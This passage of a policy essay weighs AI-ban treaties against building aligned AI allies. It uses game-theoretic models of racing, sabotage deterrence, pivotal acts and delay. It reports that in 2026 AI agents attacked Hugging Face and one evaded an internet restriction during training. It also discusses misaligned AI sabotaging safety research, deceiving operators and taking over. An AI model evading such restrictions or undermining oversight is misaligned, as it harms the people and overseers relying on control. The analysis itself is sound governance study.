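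The threefold rate is uncertain. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, that range gives an efficiency gain of about 6 to 150 times. The rate of 2.5 times a year that Aguirre cites for image recognition would give about 16 times.

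Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 7, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar invention could make the limits obsolete before regulators noticed.

This is the main reason for restricting research. If the restrictions reduced efficiency gains to, say, 20 percent a year, a fixed limit would allow about 6 times the original training after ten years, compared with about 59,000 times at the threefold rate. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. On that view, restrictions on computing can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it forever.

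Restricting research has probably become harder since the draft appeared. The draft's inspections focus on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing AIs could speed up AI research much. A year later, the agents in Chen and colleagues' alignment experiments were inventing and testing training methods on single chips. Agents might search for more efficient training methods in much the same way, and limits on large training runs would not cover that work. To detect it, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask existing models to do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting new training.

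### How long could a ban last?

The table compares two invented rates of evasion, assuming that each stays the same every year.

| Chance of a successful evasion each year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 87% |

The yearly chance of a successful evasion might rise as evaders need fewer chips. If it starts at 1 percent and rises by one percentage point each year, the chance of at least one success over ten years is about 43 percent, slightly higher than at a constant 5 percent. Enforcement would lower the yearly chance. If the chance that somebody starts a secret project capable of success is 5 percent each year, but governments stop four out of five such projects in time, the yearly chance of a successful evasion is 1 percent.

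Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a much longer one. They suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree on which methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to continue development.

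Ending the ban when research has produced results makes more sense than choosing a date in advance, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. But if research went slowly, the cumulative risk of evasion would keep growing, and so would the harm from delay. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might then have to choose between waiting longer, at the risk that a secret project succeeds, and ending the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves.

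### When would a state want to cheat?

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, and both believe the winner will control it. The numbers are invented and show how much each state values the outcome.

| | State B races | State B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **State A races** | A 40, B 40 | A 100, B 0 |
| **State A holds back** | A 0, B 100 | A 60, B 60 |

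This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's game between people and AIs. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 40 each. If neither had raced, they would have gotten 60 each.

Now suppose both states believe that whoever builds a superintelligence will lose control of it and everyone will die. Mutual restraint is then worth 60 to each state, and every other outcome is worth zero. Neither state can gain by racing, even if it is sure the other will race, because it expects everyone to die either way. Governments with these beliefs would need inspectors mainly to guard against mistakes and against people who believed something else.

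Most governments would probably be somewhere in between. If each thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the winner loses control, racing alone is still worth 90, so both race. At 50 percent, racing alone is worth 50, less than the 60 from mutual restraint. But a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, because it gets 20 instead of nothing. It will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 67 percent likely to do the same. If the chance of losing control is 80 percent, that threshold falls to 17 percent.

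Governments that take the danger seriously therefore need less trust to keep an agreement, and inspections can make up for some of the trust they lack. Neither awareness of the danger nor inspections help much if leaders consider defeat as bad as extinction, as the zero for the losing state assumes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. A government that preferred defeat to extinction would have more reason to hold back, because a rival with no competitor could spend longer on safety.

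Some people think a race would improve safety. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead over China and then use part of that time for alignment work. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes both that China would not attack first and that the US government would use its lead for safety. A lead of a few months would also leave little time for alignment work.

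The first game may not describe how the two governments see their situation. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and cite research that traces claims of such a race mainly to people and companies connected with the United States. The US government has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, even allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, which would be surprising if it were determined to win. But if American leaders keep talking about a race, China may decide that it has to compete.

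*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) questions the value of winning the AI race. The performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, and Abiri concludes that a country that abandons safety rules gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. The argument is strong unless there is a hard takeoff, in which even a brief lead might be decisive. Abiri also argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation. This may be true of safety rules, but the draft treaty is meant to stop a large part of AI innovation, so its supporters can't make this argument.

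### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could restrain each other without a treaty. If one state tries to dominate the rest through AI, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they have a reason to sabotage the project first. They could secretly interfere with training, launch cyberattacks, or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek dominance through AI.

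Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say the leading AI powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, governments would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions. They would also build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

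In the first game above, B's threat would have to be quite reliable. Suppose A gets 100 if it races unhindered and 40 if B sabotages the project, because A has wasted its investment. If *s* is the chance of successful sabotage, A expects

100(1 − *s*) + 40*s*.

This is less than the 60 A gets from mutual restraint only if *s* is above 67 percent. To sabotage the project, B has to notice it in time, be willing to act, and succeed. If each has an independent 90 percent chance, *s* is about 73 percent and the threat deters A. At 80 percent each, *s* is about 51 percent and A races.

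Critics doubt all three. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government threatening nuclear retaliation can wait for an attack that everyone will recognise, but one threatening sabotage has to act while the dangerous project still looks like ordinary commercial work. It might wait too long, or attack a harmless project and start the conflict it wanted to avoid.

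Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear power over an activity that appears harmless. They think one of them might take the risk if it clearly saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By then, there might be little time left to act. The threat is therefore least believable early on, when sabotage would work best.

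It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks, and a bomb that destroys one data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model elsewhere. Some of the proposed safeguards could have unwanted effects. Putting data centres in remote places would mean fewer deaths in an attack, but it might make leaders quicker to order an attack. Openness would help rivals see that a project was harmless, but it would also help them steal from it or choose targets.

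The draft treaty ultimately relies on similar threats, since its members could also use cyberattacks and military force. But under the treaty, inspectors would already have counted the chips, and governments would already have agreed on what a violation is. This would make detection more reliable and mistaken attacks less likely, though attacking a nuclear-armed violator would be no safer.

### Pauses, calls and promises in 2026

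Several developers paused some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that in August, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

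OpenAI went further in September, after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to the Associated Press, it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic later postponed training its next leading model until January.

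These decisions are evidence that a company can stop despite competition. But each company chose what to pause and when to start again, and its decision didn't bind anyone else. The August pauses lasted weeks, whereas the treaty might have to last decades. Companies also had a commercial reason to stop, since customers and governments might not forgive another attack. That reason would be weaker for a secret military project.

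Others called for a slowdown, for example in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate the speed of development, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to hosting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could give governments some of the information that a treaty would require, but they don't slow development unless someone has the power to act on what they find.

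On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and other news outlets reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It covers how the companies supervise themselves but doesn't limit how capable their systems can be, so they can still race to build more capable ones.

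The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

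The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi had agreed to the term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) mentions only an "AI Dialogue". Neither government had agreed to discuss a ban on superintelligence as such.

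By November, the plans were somewhat more specific. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, around a summit on 18 and 19 November. Bessent also said the two countries would continue to compete. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

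A direct channel could still prevent a disaster. If a rogue AI attacked Chinese networks from American servers, US officials could warn Chinese officials before they mistook the attack for an act of war. The channel would also help governments explain a suspicious project before a rival decided to sabotage it. Scher and colleagues suggest introducing their treaty in stages, beginning with this kind of confidence-building and openness. The later stages would require the two governments to let each other count and inspect their chips, but neither government's description of the dialogue mentions inspections or limits on training.

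## Can the two strategies be combined, or does one undermine the other?

A ban might fail, and an AI built for protection might be misaligned, so many people would rather not rely on either strategy alone. Some propose using an aligned AI to enforce a ban on dangerous ones. Others would use a ban to gain time to build the aligned AI. Under both proposals, somebody has to build a very capable system while keeping everyone else from doing so.

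### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky (2022) made the best-known case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Three years later, he and Soares called for a treaty in their book.

Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If all the powerful developers held back together, weaker ones would eventually catch up. Restraint would therefore only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. An AI too weak to be dangerous wouldn't help either. Yudkowsky compared it to a sponge, which is safe but does nothing to stop a careless competitor six months behind.

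Yudkowsky concluded that the first developers to align a powerful AI must use it to stop others from building a dangerous one. His usual example was to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processors). He didn't recommend doing this, because tiny machines would have to hunt for chips all over the world, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He meant the example as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be.

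Yudkowsky also denied that any weak pivotal act exists. If people need an AI to stop every dangerous project, the AI must do something they can't, and he thought that an AI able to do this would also be able to kill everyone. Its builders would have to keep it safe by design, as engineers do with a nuclear reactor, and they couldn't practise the act a thousand times first. He thought the prospects so poor that he would have accepted an AI that had just under a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

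In this argument, the obstacle is mainly technical. A reader of another post suggested that technical and political ability can substitute for each other. A small company acting alone might need an AI that could destroy every chip on Earth, but governments that controlled the chip factories could stop most new projects with much weaker AI, or with none. Someone with enough political power may therefore be able to carry out a weak pivotal act. The treaty Yudkowsky now favours relies almost entirely on political power.

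### Who should do the preventing?

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) agreed with Yudkowsky that if one developer built a safe AI and the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably cause human extinction. But he didn't think the developer should be the one to shut the other projects down.

Critch thought that even planning a pivotal act would do harm. A company that intended to hack, sabotage or threaten its competitors would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other organisations would avoid working with it, and its own staff would suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. When employees left, competitors would learn what the company intended, fear for their safety and race harder. If the company got a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. They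 might then act rashly, using a system that could be deceiving them.

Critch's alternative is for a company to use the other surprising abilities it will probably discover before it reaches AGI as evidence. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and who can then help to regulate AI. Critch did want humanity to have ways of disabling chips in an emergency, such as devices that emit a local electromagnetic pulse, but he wanted someone other than AI developers to be responsible for them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested that many people and institutions could achieve the same result through many smaller acts. This would be harder to coordinate, but nobody would have to take such an extreme risk.

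One reader answered that people plan pivotal acts because they don't expect to persuade anyone else, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. So the dispute is largely about how governments respond to evidence. In 2026, AI agents publicly demonstrated some alarming abilities, and the US and Chinese governments began a dialogue about AI but did not agree to limit what developers may build.

### If the owners don't act

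Seth Herd thinks defence will eventually fail without nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover, but he worries that the owners of an aligned AI might do nothing. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he expects the first such AIs to follow their owners' orders rather than pursue the good of humanity, because this is probably easier to achieve and because people who run AI projects tend to like power and prefer their own values.

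If progress is fairly slow, the first of these AIs won't be able to melt the world's chips, so its owners would have to hack into competing projects and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and the owners may not dare to try. Governments would be more willing to try, but the danger of war would be greater.

Meanwhile, other people would get obedient AIs that can improve themselves. Any owner could order an AI to hide, build factories, develop new weapons and strike first. Herd thinks the first to attack would probably win, so even a peaceful owner would have a reason to attack before someone else does. Nuclear weapons create a similar danger, but only nine states have them.

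The chance of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each owner has an independent 1 percent chance of attacking each year. With nine owners, the chance of at least one attack is about 9 percent a year and about 60 percent over ten years. With 100 owners, it is about 63 percent in the first year alone. These figures assume that nobody can stop or deter an attack. If a group of owners with a large lead in resources could stop or deter attacks, as Shulman expects, the danger would grow much more slowly.

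After discussing the post with readers, Herd decided that the danger was too obvious for the first owners to ignore, and that they would probably attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with their AI, and share the benefits widely so that other governments accept it. This is still prevention, but it begins only after someone has built a powerful aligned AI, and it requires its owners to give up some of their advantage.

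### Delay first, allies later

Other plans would slow development while AIs are still too weak to take over. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AIs help developers build more capable AIs. In the other, AIs help make the next generation safe through alignment research, better risk forecasts, stronger computer security and tools for verifying agreements. He wants people to use the second loop to keep safety up with capabilities, and to hold back capabilities when safety can't keep up.

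The best time to pause would be what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AIs can greatly improve safety but cannot take control from humanity. Pausing earlier would mean less help from AI, while pausing later would mean working with systems that could take over if they chose to.

Suppose an AI becomes very useful for safety work at an ability of 8 and able to take over at 32 (these numbers are invented). If ability doubles every four months, developers have eight months between those levels. If AI speeds up research until ability doubles every month, they have two months. An agreement to allow only one doubling a year would give them two years. Better security and monitoring could also give them more time by making takeover harder. If an AI then needed an ability of 128 to take over, each of these periods would be twice as long.

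The sweet spot may not exist, since an AI that can greatly improve safety might already be able to take over. Carlsmith names two other fundamental problems. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, and a misaligned AI might sabotage that research while working honestly on making AI more capable. The practical problems are that AIs may become good at capability research before safety research, and that companies may not devote enough of them to safety. It is encouraging that Chen and colleagues' agents were already useful for some alignment research in 2026 without being able to take over, but people had defined the failures for them in advance.

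One reader objected that Carlsmith's basic model follows a single developer, whereas humanity's survival depends on what every developer does. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications to keep the model simple. But other developers affect when people can pause AI development, because a pause that outlasts the leading company's lead requires an agreement with them.

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, also sees a danger in racing ahead while promising to stop just before disaster. Practicing restraint early could make it easier later, while racing builds momentum. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) recommend that governments build an "Off Switch" now, even before they agree that a halt is necessary. This would give them the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher expect it to be needed eventually,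 but someone who hopes to rely on aligned AI for protection could also support it, because it would let people stop if alignment proved harder than expected.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that a pause should normally allow alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AIs, because the main purpose of pausing is to give that research time. Regulators would set a safety standard for each new level of capability and let developers continue once they met it. This arrangement is harder to police than a complete halt, since inspectors would have to distinguish permitted research from work that makes AI more capable.

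### Bengio's defensive laboratories

Yoshua Bengio proposed another combination in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). Governments would regulate AI, sign a treaty and accept international monitoring, while a network of non-profit laboratories would work on defences against rogue AI in case those measures failed. His summary, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, describes the network as a "plan B" that is worth having even if the danger is unlikely. The laboratories would be independent of any single government and subject to international, democratic oversight.

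Bengio wanted several laboratories in different countries so that there would be no single point of failure. If one laboratory's AI turned out to be misaligned, the others might be able to contain it. He also wanted to avoid giving anyone too much economic, political or military power. Journal of Democracy's *AI's High Stakes Risks for Democracy* quotes his warning that a few people controlling superhuman AI would have "a level of power never before seen in human history".

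The two aims require slightly different designs. Shared oversight would limit what any one owner could do with an AI. But it wouldn't prevent the AIs from all failing for the same reason if every laboratory used the same training method, and scientists who cooperate closely are likely to share methods. The laboratories would have to keep some of their work separate, which would slow progress.

Defensive AI projects would also need to be capable enough to provide useful protection. Under a strict limit on training, they could study attacks, harden software and prepare emergency measures, but they couldn't build an aligned AI much stronger than existing AIs. If the treaty exempted them from the limit, they might become the most advanced AI projects in the world, which would make them targets for spies and hostile governments. Oversight by many countries could also slow their response to an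 attack, unless those countries had agreed on some measures beforehand.

### How an ally can undermine prevention

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop a company from training a powerful aligned AI for protection, even if the company had good intentions. If its government exempted the company, other governments would have less reason to comply.

They may also have a reason to attack the project early, as Aguirre warned. Even a purely defensive system could provoke a rival. A perfect missile shield, for example, would let the country that owned it launch nuclear weapons without fearing retaliation.

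The rival's choice depends partly on what it expects to happen if it does nothing. Suppose it values the present balance of power at 60 and a life under the other country's domination at 20. An early attack on the project is worth 30 to it, after counting the damage from the war. If *p* is the chance that the project ends in domination, waiting is worth

60(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 60 − 40*p*.

The rival does better by attacking when *p* is above 75 percent, or above 50 percent if it values domination at zero. But if the project's owners can credibly promise the rival a share of control and wealth worth 45, waiting is worth at least 45 whatever happens, so it has no reason to attack. This favours shared projects like Bengio's over national ones. It is hard to make the promise credible, though, because the owners of an overwhelmingly powerful AI could break it later.

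Barnett and Scher include war among the main dangers when they compare four possible courses for AI development.

| Course of development | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful permanent regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project to gain control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
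| Restraint through threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the institute that drafted the treaty, and the ratings for a halt apply only if it works. The researchers rate the national project's risk of misuse as low because it would keep powerful AI away from most people, and its risk of a harmful permanent regime as high because the people who controlled the AI might use it to stay in power.

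A company whose AI protects a country could present the same danger. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares needing AI to protect against AI to the police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, the leading company's AI could go from slightly to vastly more capable than its rivals'. The army and the police might then depend on that company's AI to protect them from AI, including the company's own. If the system secretly obeyed the chief executive, the government could no longer rely on its own forces.

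Keeping several companies level would prevent this, but companies in a close race have less time for safety. The blog therefore suggests requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would have to check that they do both. Selling access to every internal model would make power less concentrated, but it would also give more people access to each new ability, which worsens the problem Herd raises.

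### How prevention can undermine an ally

A ban holds back the people who obey it more than those who break it. Suppose it freezes lawful development for five years, while a secret project advances at a quarter of the earlier speed. When the ban fails, the secret project has made the equivalent of 15 months of normal progress and the lawful developers have made none. If capability doubles with every four months of normal progress, the secret system is about 13 times as capable as anything that could oppose it. Its builders were also willing to break the law, so they may be less careful than average.

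Five years would give defenders enough time to install air filters, repair software and prepare emergency powers. Governments could also keep the frozen AIs working on defence. But defenders would still lack an AI ally as capable as the secret system.

Bans can concentrate power too. Carlsmith warns that an international body able to stop AI projects everywhere might start to resemble a world government. If it also decided who could resume development, it would control access to the most powerful technology. A badly designed ban might instead help authoritarian states catch up with or overtake more careful countries. He still supports building the ability to restrain AI, but thinks these dangers could sometimes outweigh the benefit of restraint, even while some risk of misalignment remains.

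### Could partial safety make the disaster worse?

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, gives a reason to doubt any halfway measure. It describes a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would improve her grip, so she would fall from higher up and might die instead of breaking a few bones. It is therefore kinder to refuse her the chalk.

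Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A serious failure will happen at some point. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that they shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure, since sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion as a puzzle and challenge readers to find the false premise.

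Failure is not certain if safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures depend on fallible people and machines, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if safety and danger kept pace on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and the later this happened, the worse it would be. These are reasons to expect failures, but they don't make one certain, particularly if people ban more powerful systems.

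Another approach is to limit the harm if AI safety measures fail. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would work against the worst disasters, but they accept that some measures make failure both less likely and less harmful. An air filter is closer to these measures than to ones that only delay failure until AI is more powerful, unless it makes people feel safe enough to build dangerous AI sooner.

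The most useful reply is to count all the failures instead of only the first. Suppose that without a safety measure, an early failure kills 10,000 people. It shocks them into stopping for good with probability *q*, and if they don't stop, a later failure kills 10 million. The measure prevents the early failure and has a probability *a* of preventing the later one as well. Refusing the measure saves more lives only if

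*q* > *a* + 0.001.

The answer depends on whether a small disaster is more likely to make people stop than the safety measure is to prevent the large one. If neither affects the later failure, the measure still saves 10,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues concede that cases like this are complicated, because their main argument ranks actions by the first failure alone.

An aligned AI that quietly defeated every weak rogue AI might only postpone failure, since people would see no disasters and might keep building dangerous systems. But its operators could publicly report each attempted attack, which would warn people without anyone having to die. A temporary ban might also only postpone failure. If chips kept improving during the ban, the first dangerous system built afterwards could be more powerful than it would have been without one.

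### When is delay worth the risk?

A comparison with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. If people build an ally now, they have a 70 percent chance of aligning it, and an aligned ally has an 80 percent chance of defending them successfully. The chance of a good outcome is

0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, or 56 percent.

If they delay and the delay holds, they have time for research and the chance of alignment rises to 90 percent. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If the delay fails because someone evades it, the chance falls to 30 percent. Let *h* be the probability that the delay holds. Delay is better when

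0.72*h* + 0.30(1 − *h*) > 0.56,

which means that *h* must be above about 62 percent. The next table changes one input at a time by 10 percentage points and gives the new value that *h* must exceed.

| Input and its original value | 10 points lower | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of aligning an ally built now (70%) | 43% | 81% |
| Chance of aligning an ally after a delay that holds (90%) | 76% | 52% |
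| Chance of a good outcome after a delay that fails (30%) | 69% | 50% |
| Chance that an aligned ally's defence holds (80%) | 58% | 65% |

The chance of aligning an ally now matters most, and the strength of the ally's defence matters least, because people would rely on that defence whether they built the ally now or after a successful delay. If the delay also improved the defence from 80 to 90 percent, *h* would only have to exceed 51 percent.

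People who disagree about alignment usually disagree about several inputs at once. A pessimist might put the chance of aligning an ally at 10 percent now and 40 percent after a delay, with a 5 percent chance of a good outcome if the delay fails. For the pessimist, delay is better if it has more than an 11 percent chance of holding. An optimist who puts the chance of alignment at 95 percent now and 97 percent later, and keeps the other original figures, would need to be about 97 percent sure the delay would hold to prefer it. The two could agree about how well treaties work and still choose opposite strategies.

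With the original figures, the length of the delay also matters. If the yearly chance of a successful evasion is 5 percent, the chance that a delay holds stays above 62 percent for about nine years. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, that period is about 48 years. If reliable alignment takes 20 years, a delay is therefore worthwhile at the 1 percent rate but not at the 5 percent rate.

Other dangers during the wait change the result only slightly. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, which over ten years raises the required value of *h* from 62 to 63 percent. If only people alive today count, the relevant figure is the roughly 0.75 percent of them who die each year, and *h* must exceed 72 percent. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and thinks at least a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile if governments could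 start and stop it sensibly.

The same method can test Bengio's combination. Suppose a ban without exemptions has a 75 percent chance of holding, which gives a 61.5 percent chance of a good outcome. Now let supervised laboratories work on defence during the ban. Their work raises the chance of a good outcome from 72 to 81 percent if the ban holds, and from 30 to 45 percent if an outside project breaks it. But there is a probability *x* that one of the laboratories loses control of its own AI and nobody can stop it. The chance of a good outcome becomes

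0.81(0.75 − *x*) + 0.45 × 0.25.

If *x* is 5 percent, this comes to about 68 percent, so the laboratories are worth having. If *x* is above about 13 percent, people would be safer without them.
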